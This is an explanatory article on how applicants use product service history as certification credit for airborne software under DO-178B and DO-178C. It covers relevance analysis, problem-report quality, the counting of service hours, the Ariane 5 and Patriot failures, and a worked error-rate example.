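# Product service history as certification evidence for airborne software under DO-178B and DO-178C

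## What service history credit is and what the standards ask for

Product service history is the record of a piece of software in use: where it ran, for how long, in which versions, and what went wrong. In civil aviation, an applicant (the company asking a certification authority to approve an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment) can submit this record as part of its case that software is safe to fly. The applicant is seeking certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies a requirement, wholly or in part. DO-178B, published in 1992, was the first standard to allow credit for service history, and DO-178C succeeded it in 2011. Applicants have used this option sparingly under both standards.

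### How authorities approve airborne software

RTCA, an American standards body, publishes DO-178B and DO-178C under the title *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues them as ED-12B and ED-12C. An applicant who follows them shows that its engineers planned, checked and documented the development properly, rather than trying to prove how rarely the software will fail. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, describe the premise that good development makes a product more likely to do what it should and less likely to do what it should not. Confidence gained this way is called design assurance.

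How much evidence an applicant needs depends on the software level. A system safety assessment determines how severe the effects of a software failure could be, and that severity sets the level: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. Each level from A to D has a set of objectives, which are numbered results the applicant has to demonstrate, such as that the test procedures are correct or that the software architecture is consistent.

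DO-178B has 66 objectives at level A and fewer at each lower level. DO-178C has 71 at level A. The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote for its own engineers, lists the five extra objectives. Two concern files of configuration data, and one concerns machine code that does not trace directly to the source code. The other two are in quality assurance, where the revisers split one old objective and added a new one.

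Neither DO-178B nor DO-178C is a regulation. The FAA recognized DO-178B as a means of gaining approval, but not the only one, in Advisory Circular 20-115B, within about six weeks of the standard's publication. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), revision D of the same circular, gives DO-178C the same standing. An applicant may choose another means, but one who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects and satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a corresponding document, AMC 20-115D, which agrees with the FAA circular in technical content as far as practicable.

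Most applicants after 1992 chose DO-178B, and according to Ferrell and Ferrell the authorities generally made the others show how their approach met the intent of its objectives. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023), written by a task force, covers applicants who want to use a different standard altogether. Claiming service history credit is a smaller departure, because the applicant still follows DO-178B or DO-178C but asks to meet some of the objectives with unusual evidence.

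### Alternative methods and previously developed software

Most objectives come with standard activities, such as reviews, analyses and tests, which produce records during development. Section 12.3 of DO-178B also covers a few alternative methods, including mathematical proof, testing with every possible input, and product service history. An alternative method changes only how the applicant satisfies an objective. The applicant has to show that the method satisfies the objective, describe the method in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC), and get the authority's agreement. The applicant uses the PSAC to propose, at the start of a project, how it will show compliance.

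Service history arguments nearly always concern previously developed software. In DO-178B, that term covers commercial off-the-shelf products, software built to some other standard, and software older than DO-178B. Ferrell and Ferrell found it hard to imagine a service history argument for anything else.

Service history appeals most to applicants whose other evidence is weakest. Suppose a supplier has sold an operating system to factories for ten years, and an avionics company wants to use it in a cockpit display. The supplier may never have written requirements in the form that DO-178B expects, or it may have them and decline to share them. It is also too late to review the design during development. The ten years of operation are available as evidence, but they have to make up for whatever is missing. Ferrell and Ferrell warn that such an applicant may need several alternative methods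 at once. They recommend a gap analysis, which checks where the available data fall short of demonstrating each objective.

For software that an authority has already approved for an aircraft, service history helps determine whether the software can be reused. Under the 2017 circular, an applicant who wants to reuse software approved under DO-178B or an earlier edition first examines its usage history. The applicant needs a plan to resolve any safety-related service difficulties, airworthiness directives (mandatory orders to correct an unsafe condition) and open problem reports with a possible safety impact. If the history is acceptable, the old software level is high enough and the software needs no changes, FAA policy lets the original approval serve as the basis for the new installation. A good service record is not enough by itself, because the credit comes from the development evidence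 behind the first approval. If the old level is too low, the circular directs the applicant to upgrade the development baseline.

### The definition and the six matters

DO-178B defines product service history as "a contiguous period of time" in which the software operates "within a known environment" and in which someone records its "successive failures". Because the period must be contiguous, an applicant cannot leave out months when the software ran badly or sat idle. The requirement for a known environment rules out sales figures for a product if the vendor had no further contact with its buyers. Years of use do not count as service history if nobody recorded the failures, even if users were satisfied.

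Under section 12.3.5 of DO-178B, whether an authority accepts the argument depends on six matters:

- configuration management, the control of versions and changes, so that it is clear which software ran when;
- the effectiveness of problem reporting;
- the stability and maturity of the software;
- the relevance of the environment in which the history accumulated;
- the actual error rates during that history;
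- the impact of modifications.

Eleven guidance statements, lettered a to k, then describe what an applicant should show. This short list was nearly all the guidance applicants had for ten years.

### The 2002 handbook and its companion report

Ferrell and Ferrell say that few applicants had tried the method by 2002 because they lacked consistent guidance and because relevance and sufficiency were difficult to demonstrate. Relevance is how closely past use resembles the proposed use, and sufficiency is whether the relevant history is long enough and well enough recorded for the credit claimed. The FAA had hired Uma and Thomas Ferrell, both consultants, to compile what was known about the subject.

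The Ferrells examined almost 200 references, many from outside aviation, in fields such as nuclear power, the military, medical devices and consumer products. They also interviewed practitioners in these fields. They found the most mature treatments in Europe, in UK Ministry of Defence standards and in the work of Adelard, a safety consultancy. In June 2001 they presented their preliminary results for criticism at a breakout session of the FAA's National Software Conference in Boston. Two documents came out in January 2002: the handbook, for applicants and FAA staff, and a report for the FAA's own planning. *Software Service History Report* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) repeats the handbook's technical content and adds the gaps and contradictions the Ferrells had found in the guidance, with ideas for resolving them.

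Neither document is FAA policy. Both carry a notice saying so, and the FAA's *Research Reports* page lists them under a similar notice. An applicant can use the handbook to prepare an argument but cannot cite it as a rule that the authority must follow.

The handbook's main contribution is a way of dividing the service history argument into four parts. The Ferrells began with the three components of the definition (problem reporting, environment and time) and split environment into two. Operation covers people, procedures and operating modes, while the narrower environment category covers the computer on which the software runs. They also widened problem reporting to include configuration management. Each part has a worksheet of questions, with a column for the evaluator's answers and another for open issues. Most of the questions trace to a lettered statement in section 12.3.5, and the rest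 come from other industries.

In the table below, the right-hand column gives the group or groups to which Ferrell and Ferrell assign each statement.

| Statement | What the applicant should do | Question group |
|---|---|---|
| a | Show that the software and its safety evidence were under configuration management throughout the history | Problem reporting |
| b | Show that users' problems were reported, recorded and retrievable, and that the data are representative | Problem reporting |
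| c | Identify configuration changes and analyse their effect on stability and maturity | Problem reporting |
| d | Analyse the intended use to show that the history is relevant | Operation, environment |
| e | Do additional verification if the old and new operating environments differ | Operation, environment |
| f | Use requirements and design data, where necessary, to confirm that the history applies | Operation, environment, problem reporting |
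| g | If reusing only a subset of the software, confirm that the environments are equivalent and find the components that normal operation never executed | Operation, environment |
| h | Analyse how safety-related problems occurred and which ones the vendor corrected | Problem reporting |
| i | Separate problems that point to a poor development process from those with causes elsewhere, such as hardware | Problem reporting, environment |
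| j | Set out in the PSAC the relevance analysis, the length of service, the definition of an error and the acceptable error rate | All four |
| k | If the actual error rate exceeds the planned one, analyse the errors and review the analysis with the authority | Problem reporting |

Under statement f, an applicant that turns to service history because it has no design records may need those records to make the history count. Ferrell and Ferrell read the statement leniently. The wording is "may require", and they think that problem reports, version dates and descriptions of patches could supply enough information, with the design data as a fallback. That is a fair reading of the text, but it helps only an applicant whose vendor kept detailed logs.

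### What DO-178C changed

RTCA and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in December 2004 to revise DO-178B. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that the committee was to do this "without raising the bar", because DO-178B already struck a reasonable balance between effort and confidence. Industrial partners had asked for better guidance on commercial software and alternative methods. Pothon lists service history among the unclear descriptions, which suggests that it needed clearer explanation more than new requirements.

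DO-178C left the definition of product service history unchanged. The section moved from 12.3.5 to 12.3.4 because formal methods (the mathematical proofs) moved to their own supplement. The committee replaced the old lettered guidance with four subsections: relevance of the history, sufficiency of the accumulated history, the collection and analysis of problems, and the information that belongs in the PSAC. The FAA tool gives the new text its highest rating for both the amount of change and the effect on an engineer's review, and it advises bringing in a technical specialist whenever an applicant tries the method. It attributes the rewrite to "some research done by the FAA" without naming the research. The Ferrells' study is the obvious candidate, since both Ferrells are among the tool's contributors.

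*Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) compares the standards. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime wrote it at Thales Avionics under an FAA contract to update the Ferrells' work, and like that work it is research, not policy. It lists seven matters under DO-178C and six under DO-178B. The addition is the length of the service history, which DO-178B had left to the PSAC.

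Several other requirements are new or much more explicit. The applicant now counts flight hours for software that runs continuously, and the number of demands for software that runs only when called on. The applicant has to show that this count is accurate and complete, and that the history exercised the needed capabilities in all operational modes with the relevant combinations of input data. Code that was inactive during the history has to stay inactive in the new installation. The use and results of the history now go through the system safety assessment, so the software team can no longer settle them alone.

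On sufficiency, Mutuel and colleagues extract four things that determine how much history an applicant needs:

- the safety objectives for the software, together with its level;
- any differences between the old environment and the new one;
- the particular objectives that the history is supposed to satisfy;
- whatever other evidence the applicant has for those same objectives.

Section 12.3 of DO-178C also suggests an assurance case as one way for an applicant to justify any alternative method. An assurance case is a document that sets out the argument from each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. According to the FAA tool, this technique is new to DO-178C, and engineers will generally need specialist help to evaluate an assurance case.

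It is debatable whether these changes made the requirements stricter. DO-178C keeps most of the old demands, including configuration control, analysis of changes and comparison of environments. But applicants have lost the room for vagueness that may have helped them under DO-178B.

Mutuel and colleagues note that DO-178C does not quantify its criteria for service history, so the applicant and the authority have to agree case by case on how much is enough. The amount depends partly on how much the two environments differ, so an applicant has to compare them before it can determine how many hours it needs.

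## Showing that past use resembles the proposed use

The relevance analysis in statement d of DO-178B compares the original domain, where the history accumulated, with the target domain, where the applicant wants to use the software. Statement j(1) places the analysis in the PSAC, so the authority can object early.

If the two uses differ fundamentally, Ferrell and Ferrell consider the software unsuitable for the target domain, and the question of credit does not arise. Smaller differences lead to the additional verification in statement e. DO-178B does not list which features of the environments an applicant should compare. The Ferrells tried to supply that list in their worksheets on operation and environment.

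### Comparing operation

The applicant first checks that each function it needs in the target domain ran in the original domain. Ferrell and Ferrell call this the most fundamental basis for service history credit, and they expect the needed functions to be a subset of those in the history. The applicant also compares the operating modes in the two domains and the ranges of each function's inputs and outputs.

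Ideally the history includes abnormal as well as normal operation, because backup and fault tolerance features run only when something has gone wrong. An operating system that has run for ten years in a factory with a steady power supply may have almost no history of recovering from power interruptions, which it might have to do regularly in an aircraft.

Similarity also depends on people and procedures. The error rate may be low because skilled operators have learned to avoid a sequence of commands that crashes the software. They may also catch wrong outputs before they cause harm and never report them. The Ferrells therefore want the applicant to note what training the original operators had and to plan similar training for the new ones. They also ask about changes in technology, such as a move from manual to automatic use or from a standalone machine to a network. If a technician used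 to read each result before acting on it, and the new system passes the result straight to another computer, a safeguard has been lost even though the software is the same.

The applicant should also be cautious if the original use was less critical than the new one. In that case, the Ferrells recommend examining the types and severity of past errors and any problems still open.

### Comparing the computers

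The comparison between the old and new machines has to cover more than whether the program runs on both. The Ferrells' list of things to compare includes processing time, memory, accuracy, precision, communication services, queues, priorities, built-in tests and error recovery. A program that always met its deadlines with time to spare on its old processor may miss them on a new one that it shares with other programs.

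The handbook says an applicant should claim credit only for installations with the same or similar hardware. If the vendor changed the hardware partway through the history, the applicant has to decide whether the earlier period still counts. The applicant also has to compare configuration data and other parameters, since different settings can make the same code behave differently.

Much of this information is hard to get. Problem reports do not usually describe the computer in enough detail, so the applicant may have to rely on product manuals or, under statement f, on requirements and design data. The applicant can also look at the vendor's past modifications. If the vendor repeatedly had to change the software to suit particular machines, the applicant has reason to expect problems on a new machine.

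These comparisons can rule out most of a product's service history. The Ferrells give the example of a product with 10,000 copies in use, of which only 10 run in settings similar to the proposed one. If each copy has run for 1,000 hours, the applicant can use only ten thousand of the product's ten million service hours. The other 9,990 copies still matter because their users' complaints may have led the vendor to change the software, and the applicant has to check that those changes did not harm the functions it needs.

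### Functions that never ran

Components that the applicant finds were not executed under statement g may need additional verification. The statement does not cover functions that the applicant will leave unused, but Ferrell and Ferrell think DO-178B's rules for deactivated code (code that is present but should never run) may apply to them.

Finding the unexecuted components is difficult because a problem report may be the only evidence that anybody used a function. If a function has no reports, it may have worked perfectly for years, or no user may ever have called it. Counting more service hours does not help the applicant tell these cases apart.

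The companion report suggests several ways around this. The applicant can survey past users about which functions they used and write tests for code that rarely or never runs in normal operation. The Ferrells also propose research into automated tools that would search the code for keywords associated with abnormal processing. They call the combination service history plus "focused reverse engineering". This is sensible, but the search requires access to the code, which a commercial vendor may refuse.

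### Faults that the old system concealed

Software usually sits inside a larger system, and that system may have protected it. Engineers often surround a bought-in component with a wrapper, which is extra code that checks or filters what goes in and out. If the wrapper removed every malformed input, the history contains no evidence of how the component handles them. Fault tolerance in the old computer can similarly hide errors by correcting them before anyone notices. A computer with poor error handling can instead make the software look worse than it is.

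Ferrell and Ferrell say the biggest gap in DO-178B's treatment of the environment is that it does not direct applicants to look for suppressed faults. In principle, an applicant could use fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back through its possible causes, to estimate how many errors came from the software itself, but Ferrell and Ferrell found that the necessary data are seldom available. They recommend documenting the exact circumstances in which the software ran and using the same or a similar wrapper in the new system. Any new wrapper is a difference between the two domains, so the applicant has to consider how it affects the relevance of the history.

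A product that thousands of people use in many different ways receives a wider range of inputs than one that does a single job, so its users are more likely to find latent faults, which the vendor can then fix. Yet the applicant cannot use the hours from dissimilar settings to calculate an error rate for the target domain, because the software was doing different work. The Ferrells also ask what to do about safety problems that occurred only in those excluded settings. They say common sense dictates concern, but the error rate does not account for these problems. The reasonable course is to investigate the faults found in dissimilar settings and leave the hours out of the total.

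### Ariane 5

Ferrell and Ferrell illustrate the relevance problem with two well-known cases in which software that had worked in one setting failed in another. Neither involved civil certification.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

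One function of this software aligned the measuring platform before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the function, but the project kept it so that both rockets would use common software.

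Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. During the flight, a value related to this velocity became too large for the software to convert from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The conversion was unprotected, so the computer running the software shut down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

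Engineers had looked for errors of this kind. They found seven variables at risk, protected four, and left the other three because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin made protection unnecessary. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference system.

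According to the handbook, a study of either the target operations or the target environment could have found the fault. The Lions inquiry supports this, concluding that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the failure. But both the study and the test would have needed the new trajectory. An analyst working only from the specification could have compared every listed input range and found nothing wrong.

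The good record on Ariane 4 also made people less inclined to examine the software. Lions presumes that the project kept the alignment function because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well. In the full system simulations, the project replaced the real inertial units with software models, partly because it considered the units fully qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. Its first recommendation, listed in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run only the software functions needed in flight.

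### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to software.

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, with crews running it for only a few hours at one location before moving on. In the Gulf, the Army used it against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5, and generally kept the batteries in permanent positions. The battery at Dhahran had been running continuously for over 100 hours.

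The system counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a target would appear next, the computer converted this count to a real number, and its 24-bit registers lost some precision in the process. The error grew with the count. As it grew, the range gate, the area of sky in which the radar looked for the target, moved away from the target's true position. GAO gives these figures:

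| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the range gate. The shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time, so four hours of operation against a Mach 2 aircraft would have produced a shift of only about 11 metres. Years of use in the original role might not have revealed the fault.

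Ferrell and Ferrell think analysis could hardly have caught this problem, because the system behaved as specified and the clock error became a serious defect only when the Army redefined the environment. GAO's account makes that view hard to accept in full. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours. The office's officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Simple extrapolation gives a limit of about 20 hours, but the Army did not use the data to make this calculation.

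Officials assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A message to users on 21 February warned of "very long run times" without specifying how long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

So the fault was detectable, and the Ferrells' own worksheet includes time, accuracy and precision among the things to compare. Their pessimism is better justified for an analysis done before deployment. The Army did not yet know how its crews would use the system, and an analyst cannot compare the service history with a target domain that nobody has described correctly.

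Lions argues that the specification of every mission-critical device should declare its operating limits. In both cases, a stated limit, such as a maximum horizontal velocity or a maximum number of hours between restarts, would have given engineers a definite value to check against the new use.

### The 2016 comparison procedure

Mutuel and colleagues offer a more detailed procedure than the handbook's, covering both software and electronic hardware. They accept history from any original domain, including non-aviation use and long endurance tests, if the applicant can demonstrate similarity. They know of no numerical threshold for sufficient similarity.

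The applicant begins with the product's identity and configuration. A different part number does not rule out the history if the applicant can show that the change does not affect the history's validity, as when a vendor cleans up code without altering what it does. But showing that the new version has the same form, fit and function is not enough. The applicant needs a detailed change history, and the analysis of each change should consider whether the earlier service data remain valid.

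The comparison also covers external interfaces, which for software include every means of exchanging data with the outside. Mutuel and colleagues describe a unit with two redundant inputs, where the original installation used one and the new installation uses the other. Each input may trigger different software functions, even though the two look interchangeable. The applicant therefore has to examine the architecture or test both arrangements before relying on the history.

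The functional configuration determines which functions are active and what values they use, such as the threshold of a filter. If it differs between the past and proposed uses, the applicant can try to show similar behaviour through further analysis, inspection or testing. The applicant may also claim history only for the functions that were active in both uses, if the service data identify them. Without information to support either approach, the applicant cannot use the history and has to run extensive new tests instead.

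The applicant compares the volume, frequency and range of the data that the product receives in each use. In one example, a component checks for data every 20 milliseconds and declares a failure if the gap between messages exceeds 100 milliseconds. In the original system, messages arrived about every 40 milliseconds. If the new system sends them every 100 milliseconds, a slight delay could trigger a false failure. If it sends them every 10 milliseconds, the component may lose some. The applicant has to evaluate either change. Mutuel and colleagues regard the old service data as irrelevant where the new message sizes and rates are more demanding and the effect is hard to predict.

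The service history is acceptable if the original range of values was at least as wide as the new one. If it was narrower, the applicant has to either show from existing tests that the product can handle the new values or do additional checks to cover the gap. The Ariane software would have failed this comparison if someone had included the new trajectory. The Patriot's clock error might still have gone undetected, because continuous running time is not among the data characteristics that Mutuel and colleagues list.

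Finally, the applicant compares physical conditions such as temperature, vibration, lightning and electrical interference, which matter mostly for hardware. Harsher conditions in the original domain may have caused more physical faults than will occur in the new installation, so the record may look worse than it should. If the new conditions are harsher, the applicant may need endurance tests to supplement the history.

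## Problem reports, versions and the counting of service hours

After excluding installations that do not resemble the proposed one, the applicant has a log of problems and some amount of use. Dividing the number of errors by the amount of use gives an error rate. However, a vendor usually keeps its log to support customers, and it may have no record of hours.

### From a problem log to an error rate

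Ferrell and Ferrell consider the configuration management requirement in statement a unavoidable. An applicant who doesn't know which version each user was running can't tell which version failed and has no basis for calculating an error rate.

Under statement c, uncontrolled changes to the executable object code (the machine code that the computer runs) may invalidate the history. The Ferrells also regard such changes as a sign of a deficient development process. An evaluator can look for them by searching for problem reports that describe a software fix for which the vendor has no record of a new version.

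Statement b requires problem reports to be representative and retrievable. DO-178B has no guideline on what each report should contain, but the questions in the Ferrells' worksheet amount to a minimum list: the version that failed, the cause, the fix, the version that contains the fix, and a safety classification.

Applicants need to know the cause of each reported problem to separate design and coding errors from hardware and requirements problems under statement i. A log too sparse for this may itself indicate an inadequate process. The fix also matters, because a change in how people use the product can make the earlier data irrelevant, as can a change of hardware.

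Safety-related problems need the separate analysis in statement h. For corrected problems, the Ferrells want enough data after the last fix to show that it worked and that no new safety problem appeared. If a safety problem is still open, the applicant has to show that it will not affect the new use. This is difficult because the history counts only if the two environments are similar, and then the problem probably matters in both. The applicant has the best chance if the trigger is missing from an otherwise similar installation, for example because the problem arises only with an accessory that the aircraft will not carry.

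The applicant sets out the rules for the calculation in the PSAC. Under statement j(2), it gives the length of the service period and explains how it calculated the hours, including how it treated operating modes and independently operating copies and how it defines normal operation. Under j(3), it defines what counted as an error and why. The vendor should have applied one definition throughout, since otherwise the error rate can change only because errors were counted differently. Under j(4), the applicant proposes an acceptable error rate and justifies it in relation to system safety.

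Setting the rate before analyzing the data is meant to stop an applicant from choosing a target that the data happen to meet. This protection is limited because the vendor's log already exists and the applicant may have seen it before writing the plan. Any particular rate is also hard to justify. According to another section of DO-178B, a software level does not imply a failure rate, so the applicant cannot derive the rate from the level. Ferrell and Ferrell see a direct conflict between j(4) and the principle that software reliability figures cannot justify safety.

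An actual rate higher than the planned one does not automatically defeat the claim, because the applicant can review the errors with the authority under statement k. In the Ferrells' timeline, the applicant either validates or renegotiates the rate in the Software Accomplishment Summary, the end-of-project report on how the applicant complied.

### Why logs contain too few errors

An error reaches the log only if somebody notices and reports it and the vendor records it. Some software cannot trap errors, so it continues running and produces wrong results without any message. Such a product can have a very short problem log. The Ferrells therefore recommend checking whether the log includes warnings and interruptions of service, which may be the only visible signs of a fault.

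Users may not know that the vendor wants to hear about problems, or the vendor may have discouraged them from calling. Users also tend to stop reporting a fault once they can work around it. For example, a crew that can clear a frozen display by reselecting the page might report the problem only once.

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep the number of published problems low. Without hiding anything, they can lower the number by classifying software errors as user errors or product features. Some vendors treat problems found by their own staff differently from those found by customers, or do not ask customers to report a known fault again. If 40 users report the same failure and the vendor makes a single entry, an error rate based on entries will be 40 times too low. Duplicates can also inflate the count, for example when an impatient user calls several times about one failure. Without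 a consistent policy, the count depends on which support employee took the call.

"No fault found" cases are a further difficulty in aviation. A crew reports a malfunction, a mechanic removes the unit, and the workshop tests it and finds that it works. Often the unit was sound and the trouble lay in a connector or another system. But a software fault that requires an unusual combination of inputs or timing can produce the same result, because the bench test may not recreate those conditions and removing the power may have cleared the fault. An applicant who leaves out all these cases is assuming that none of them were software failures. Calculating the error rate both with and without them would be more informative.

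Ferrell and Ferrell suggest comparing the number of log entries with the number of service calls, and the kinds of problem in the log with the vendor's warranty claims. The applicant can also ask for the published support policy to find out whether the vendor invited users to report problems. These checks may reveal a poor log, but they cannot recover unreported failures. If doubts remain about whether the data are representative, the applicant can still search them for safety-critical problems without claiming any credit.

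Mutuel and colleagues also found shortcomings in how companies collect service data. They conclude that the need for detailed, properly classified reports affects not only problem reporting but also the design of the maintenance system and the process for analysing changes. This advice is useful to a company that expects to make a service history argument several years from now, but it is little help to an applicant whose chosen product already has ten years of poor records.

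### Problems that become dangerous in a new setting

A vendor classifies problems by their effects on its existing customers. If an industrial display occasionally freezes for two seconds and then recovers, the vendor could reasonably label the problem minor, since in a factory it may be a nuisance. During a landing, the same freeze could deprive a pilot of information he or she needs immediately. The Patriot's clock error similarly became serious only when crews used the system in a new way.

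The Ferrells recommend reviewing every problem that the vendor classified as unrelated to safety, to see whether it could affect safety in the target domain. DO-178B does not explicitly require this review, and they wanted new guidance to add the requirement. The link to the system safety assessment in DO-178C makes it harder for an applicant to accept the vendor's classifications without checking them.

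The vendor's priorities also affect which problems remain open. The vendor may fix a harmless fault that thousands of customers complain about before a dangerous one that only a few have encountered. The number of open problems is therefore a poor guide to their importance.

Authorities now have common guidance on problems that are still open at approval. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) and the FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), which is Advisory Circular 20-189, describe an acceptable means of compliance, though an applicant may propose another. Under the FAA version, the applicant assigns each open problem to one of at least four classes:

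- significant, if it could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with the operating rules;
- functional, if it has an actual or potential effect on a function;
- process, if it records a departure from the development process that cannot affect safety or function;
- life cycle data, if it concerns a deficiency in the development records that is not linked to a process problem.

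If more than one class applies, the applicant chooses the one highest on this list. The applicant should resolve a significant problem before approval unless there is enough mitigation or justification to make the safety effect acceptable. A summary report describes each open problem, the conditions in which it occurs and any resulting limitations.

A supplier may not know how an aircraft manufacturer will install its equipment. If a problem could be functional or significant depending on the installation, FAA guidance directs the supplier to classify it as significant. This is a sensible default for reused software, but a vendor outside aviation would have had no reason to follow it. The applicant then has to reclassify the problems using whatever descriptions the vendor wrote.

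Problem report classifications in older aviation logs may also need converting. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2018-09* (2020), several companies had been using a classification from DO-248C, which provides supporting information for DO-178C. The FAA's *Best Practices for Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) relates those classes to the new ones.

### Which hours count

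Service history is supposed to show that users have repeatedly exercised the required functions and that the functions worked. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that, strictly speaking, this has nothing to do with time. Hours are a convenient substitute because users are more likely to have exercised every function as more time passes.

Total flight time is a poor measure of service for software that runs only occasionally. If a function operates only during landing, flight time greatly exaggerates its use. Depending on the software, the applicant may do better counting landings, execution cycles or operator requests for information. Different units can be confused, however. After the Aloha Airlines accident in 1988, investigators found that people were mistaking flight cycles for flight hours, and the FAA issued a bulletin on the subject for aircraft maintenance.

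Even a large and accurate total of service hours may include very little time spent handling errors and other exceptional conditions, when the software is most likely to fail. The Ferrells suggest research into a method for estimating how processing time divides between routine and exceptional work.

Patches further complicate the count of service hours. When a vendor releases one, some users install it and others do not, so the fleet is running two versions. A few more patches can split the history into many small pieces. The Ferrells allow an applicant to combine hours from different versions only if those versions are clearly similar to the one the applicant intends to use.

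A fix for a safety problem may also reset the count of service hours to zero. The argument for a reset is that the hours were accumulated on a different version of the software, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. Some software reliability models reset the time after a major change, while others keep the earlier data and adjust for the change. An applicant who wants to keep the old hours needs a convincing analysis of what the fix affected.

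Under statement j(2), the applicant can add the hours from independently operating copies. Ferrell and Ferrell infer that the copies should produce statistically independent error rates, so running them on separate machines is not enough. The two inertial units on Ariane 5 ran identical software and failed at almost the same time. Counting both would have doubled the hours without providing a second independent test of the software. If error rates differ noticeably between groups of copies, the users may have recorded errors differently, or their environments may be less similar than the applicant thought.

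### An invented example

Suppose an applicant wants credit for a function that runs only at landing. The software has flown on 50 aircraft for four years, and each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. The vendor corrected a safety-related fault 18 months ago, but operators installed the correction gradually, so only 40 percent of the flight hours since then used the corrected version. An average flight lasts two hours, and the function runs for 150 seconds per flight.

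| What the applicant counts | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All flight hours | 50 aircraft × 3,000 hours × 4 years | 600,000 |
| Flight hours since the safety fix | 50 aircraft × 3,000 hours × 1.5 years | 225,000 |
| Flight hours with the fixed version | 225,000 × 40% | 90,000 |
| Hours for which the function ran | 45,000 flights × 150 seconds ÷ 3,600 | 1,875 |

The final figure is one 320th of the first. Most of the reduction comes from the short running time at each landing. If the applicant could prove that the safety fix did not affect the landing function, it might also count the older versions' hours. Even then, the function would have run for only 12,500 hours over 300,000 landings.

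The applicant also has to match the errors to the hours. Suppose the log contains six failures of the landing function, three of them in the fixed version. Dividing six by all 600,000 flight hours gives one failure in 100,000 hours. For the fixed version alone, the rate is one in 30,000 flight hours, or one in 15,000 landings, or one in 625 hours of running time. Combining the versions makes the current one look more than three times as reliable as it is, because most of the flight hours came from older versions.

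These last three figures are the same rate in different units, and any of them would predict the same number of failures for a fleet making similar flights. The unit matters if the target aircraft fly differently. On half-hour flights, an aircraft lands four times as often per flight hour, so the old rate per flight hour would be too low by a factor of four. A rate per landing would still apply if the landings were similar.

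All of this assumes that the log is complete. If crews reported only one failure in three, the true rate for the fixed version would be one in 5,000 landings. The statistical question of what an applicant could infer from zero failures belongs in the discussion of the method's limits.

### What the standards leave undefined

DO-178B has no minimum duration for a service history. Committees discussing the subject generally assumed that more critical software needed a longer record, but could not agree on the periods. DO-178B also has no rule for weighting errors by severity. Ferrell and Ferrell observe that a few safety-related failures should count for more than many cosmetic ones, but statement k refers only to an error rate. An applicant could therefore meet its planned rate despite a few serious failures, or exceed it because of many trivial ones. Statement h requires an analysis of the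 safety problems, but DO-178B does not connect that analysis to the error rate.

The grounds for restarting the count of service hours are also undefined. The Ferrells could not tell whether an applicant should calculate an error rate for each version or one for all versions together, or whether it could use only the last two years. Error rates usually rise after a major release and fall as the vendor corrects the new faults. An applicant free to choose the starting date could begin after the worst period and still present a contiguous history. The authority can prevent this by agreeing on the dates and the restart rule in the PSAC, along with the error rate.

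Under DO-178C, an applicant would count demands on the landing function (45,000 landings in the invented example) instead of flight hours, which partly solves the problem of exposure time. But DO-178C has no minimum number of hours or demands, no formula for weighting errors and no general rule for when to restart the count.

RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) commissioned a report on product service history, which the committee had discussed while preparing a supplement on commercial and open-source software. The report is to describe where members agreed, where they did not, and what information they would need to settle their disagreements. RTCA scheduled the committee to complete its final review by June 2025, but EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* page, which covers the joint work, lists the report as a draft.

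## Why service history is rarely enough on its own

The standards do not specify a number of service hours, but an applicant can calculate how many it would need to support a particular failure rate. For the most critical software, that is more hours than any fleet is likely to fly. Service history of any length also provides no direct evidence for many of the objectives.

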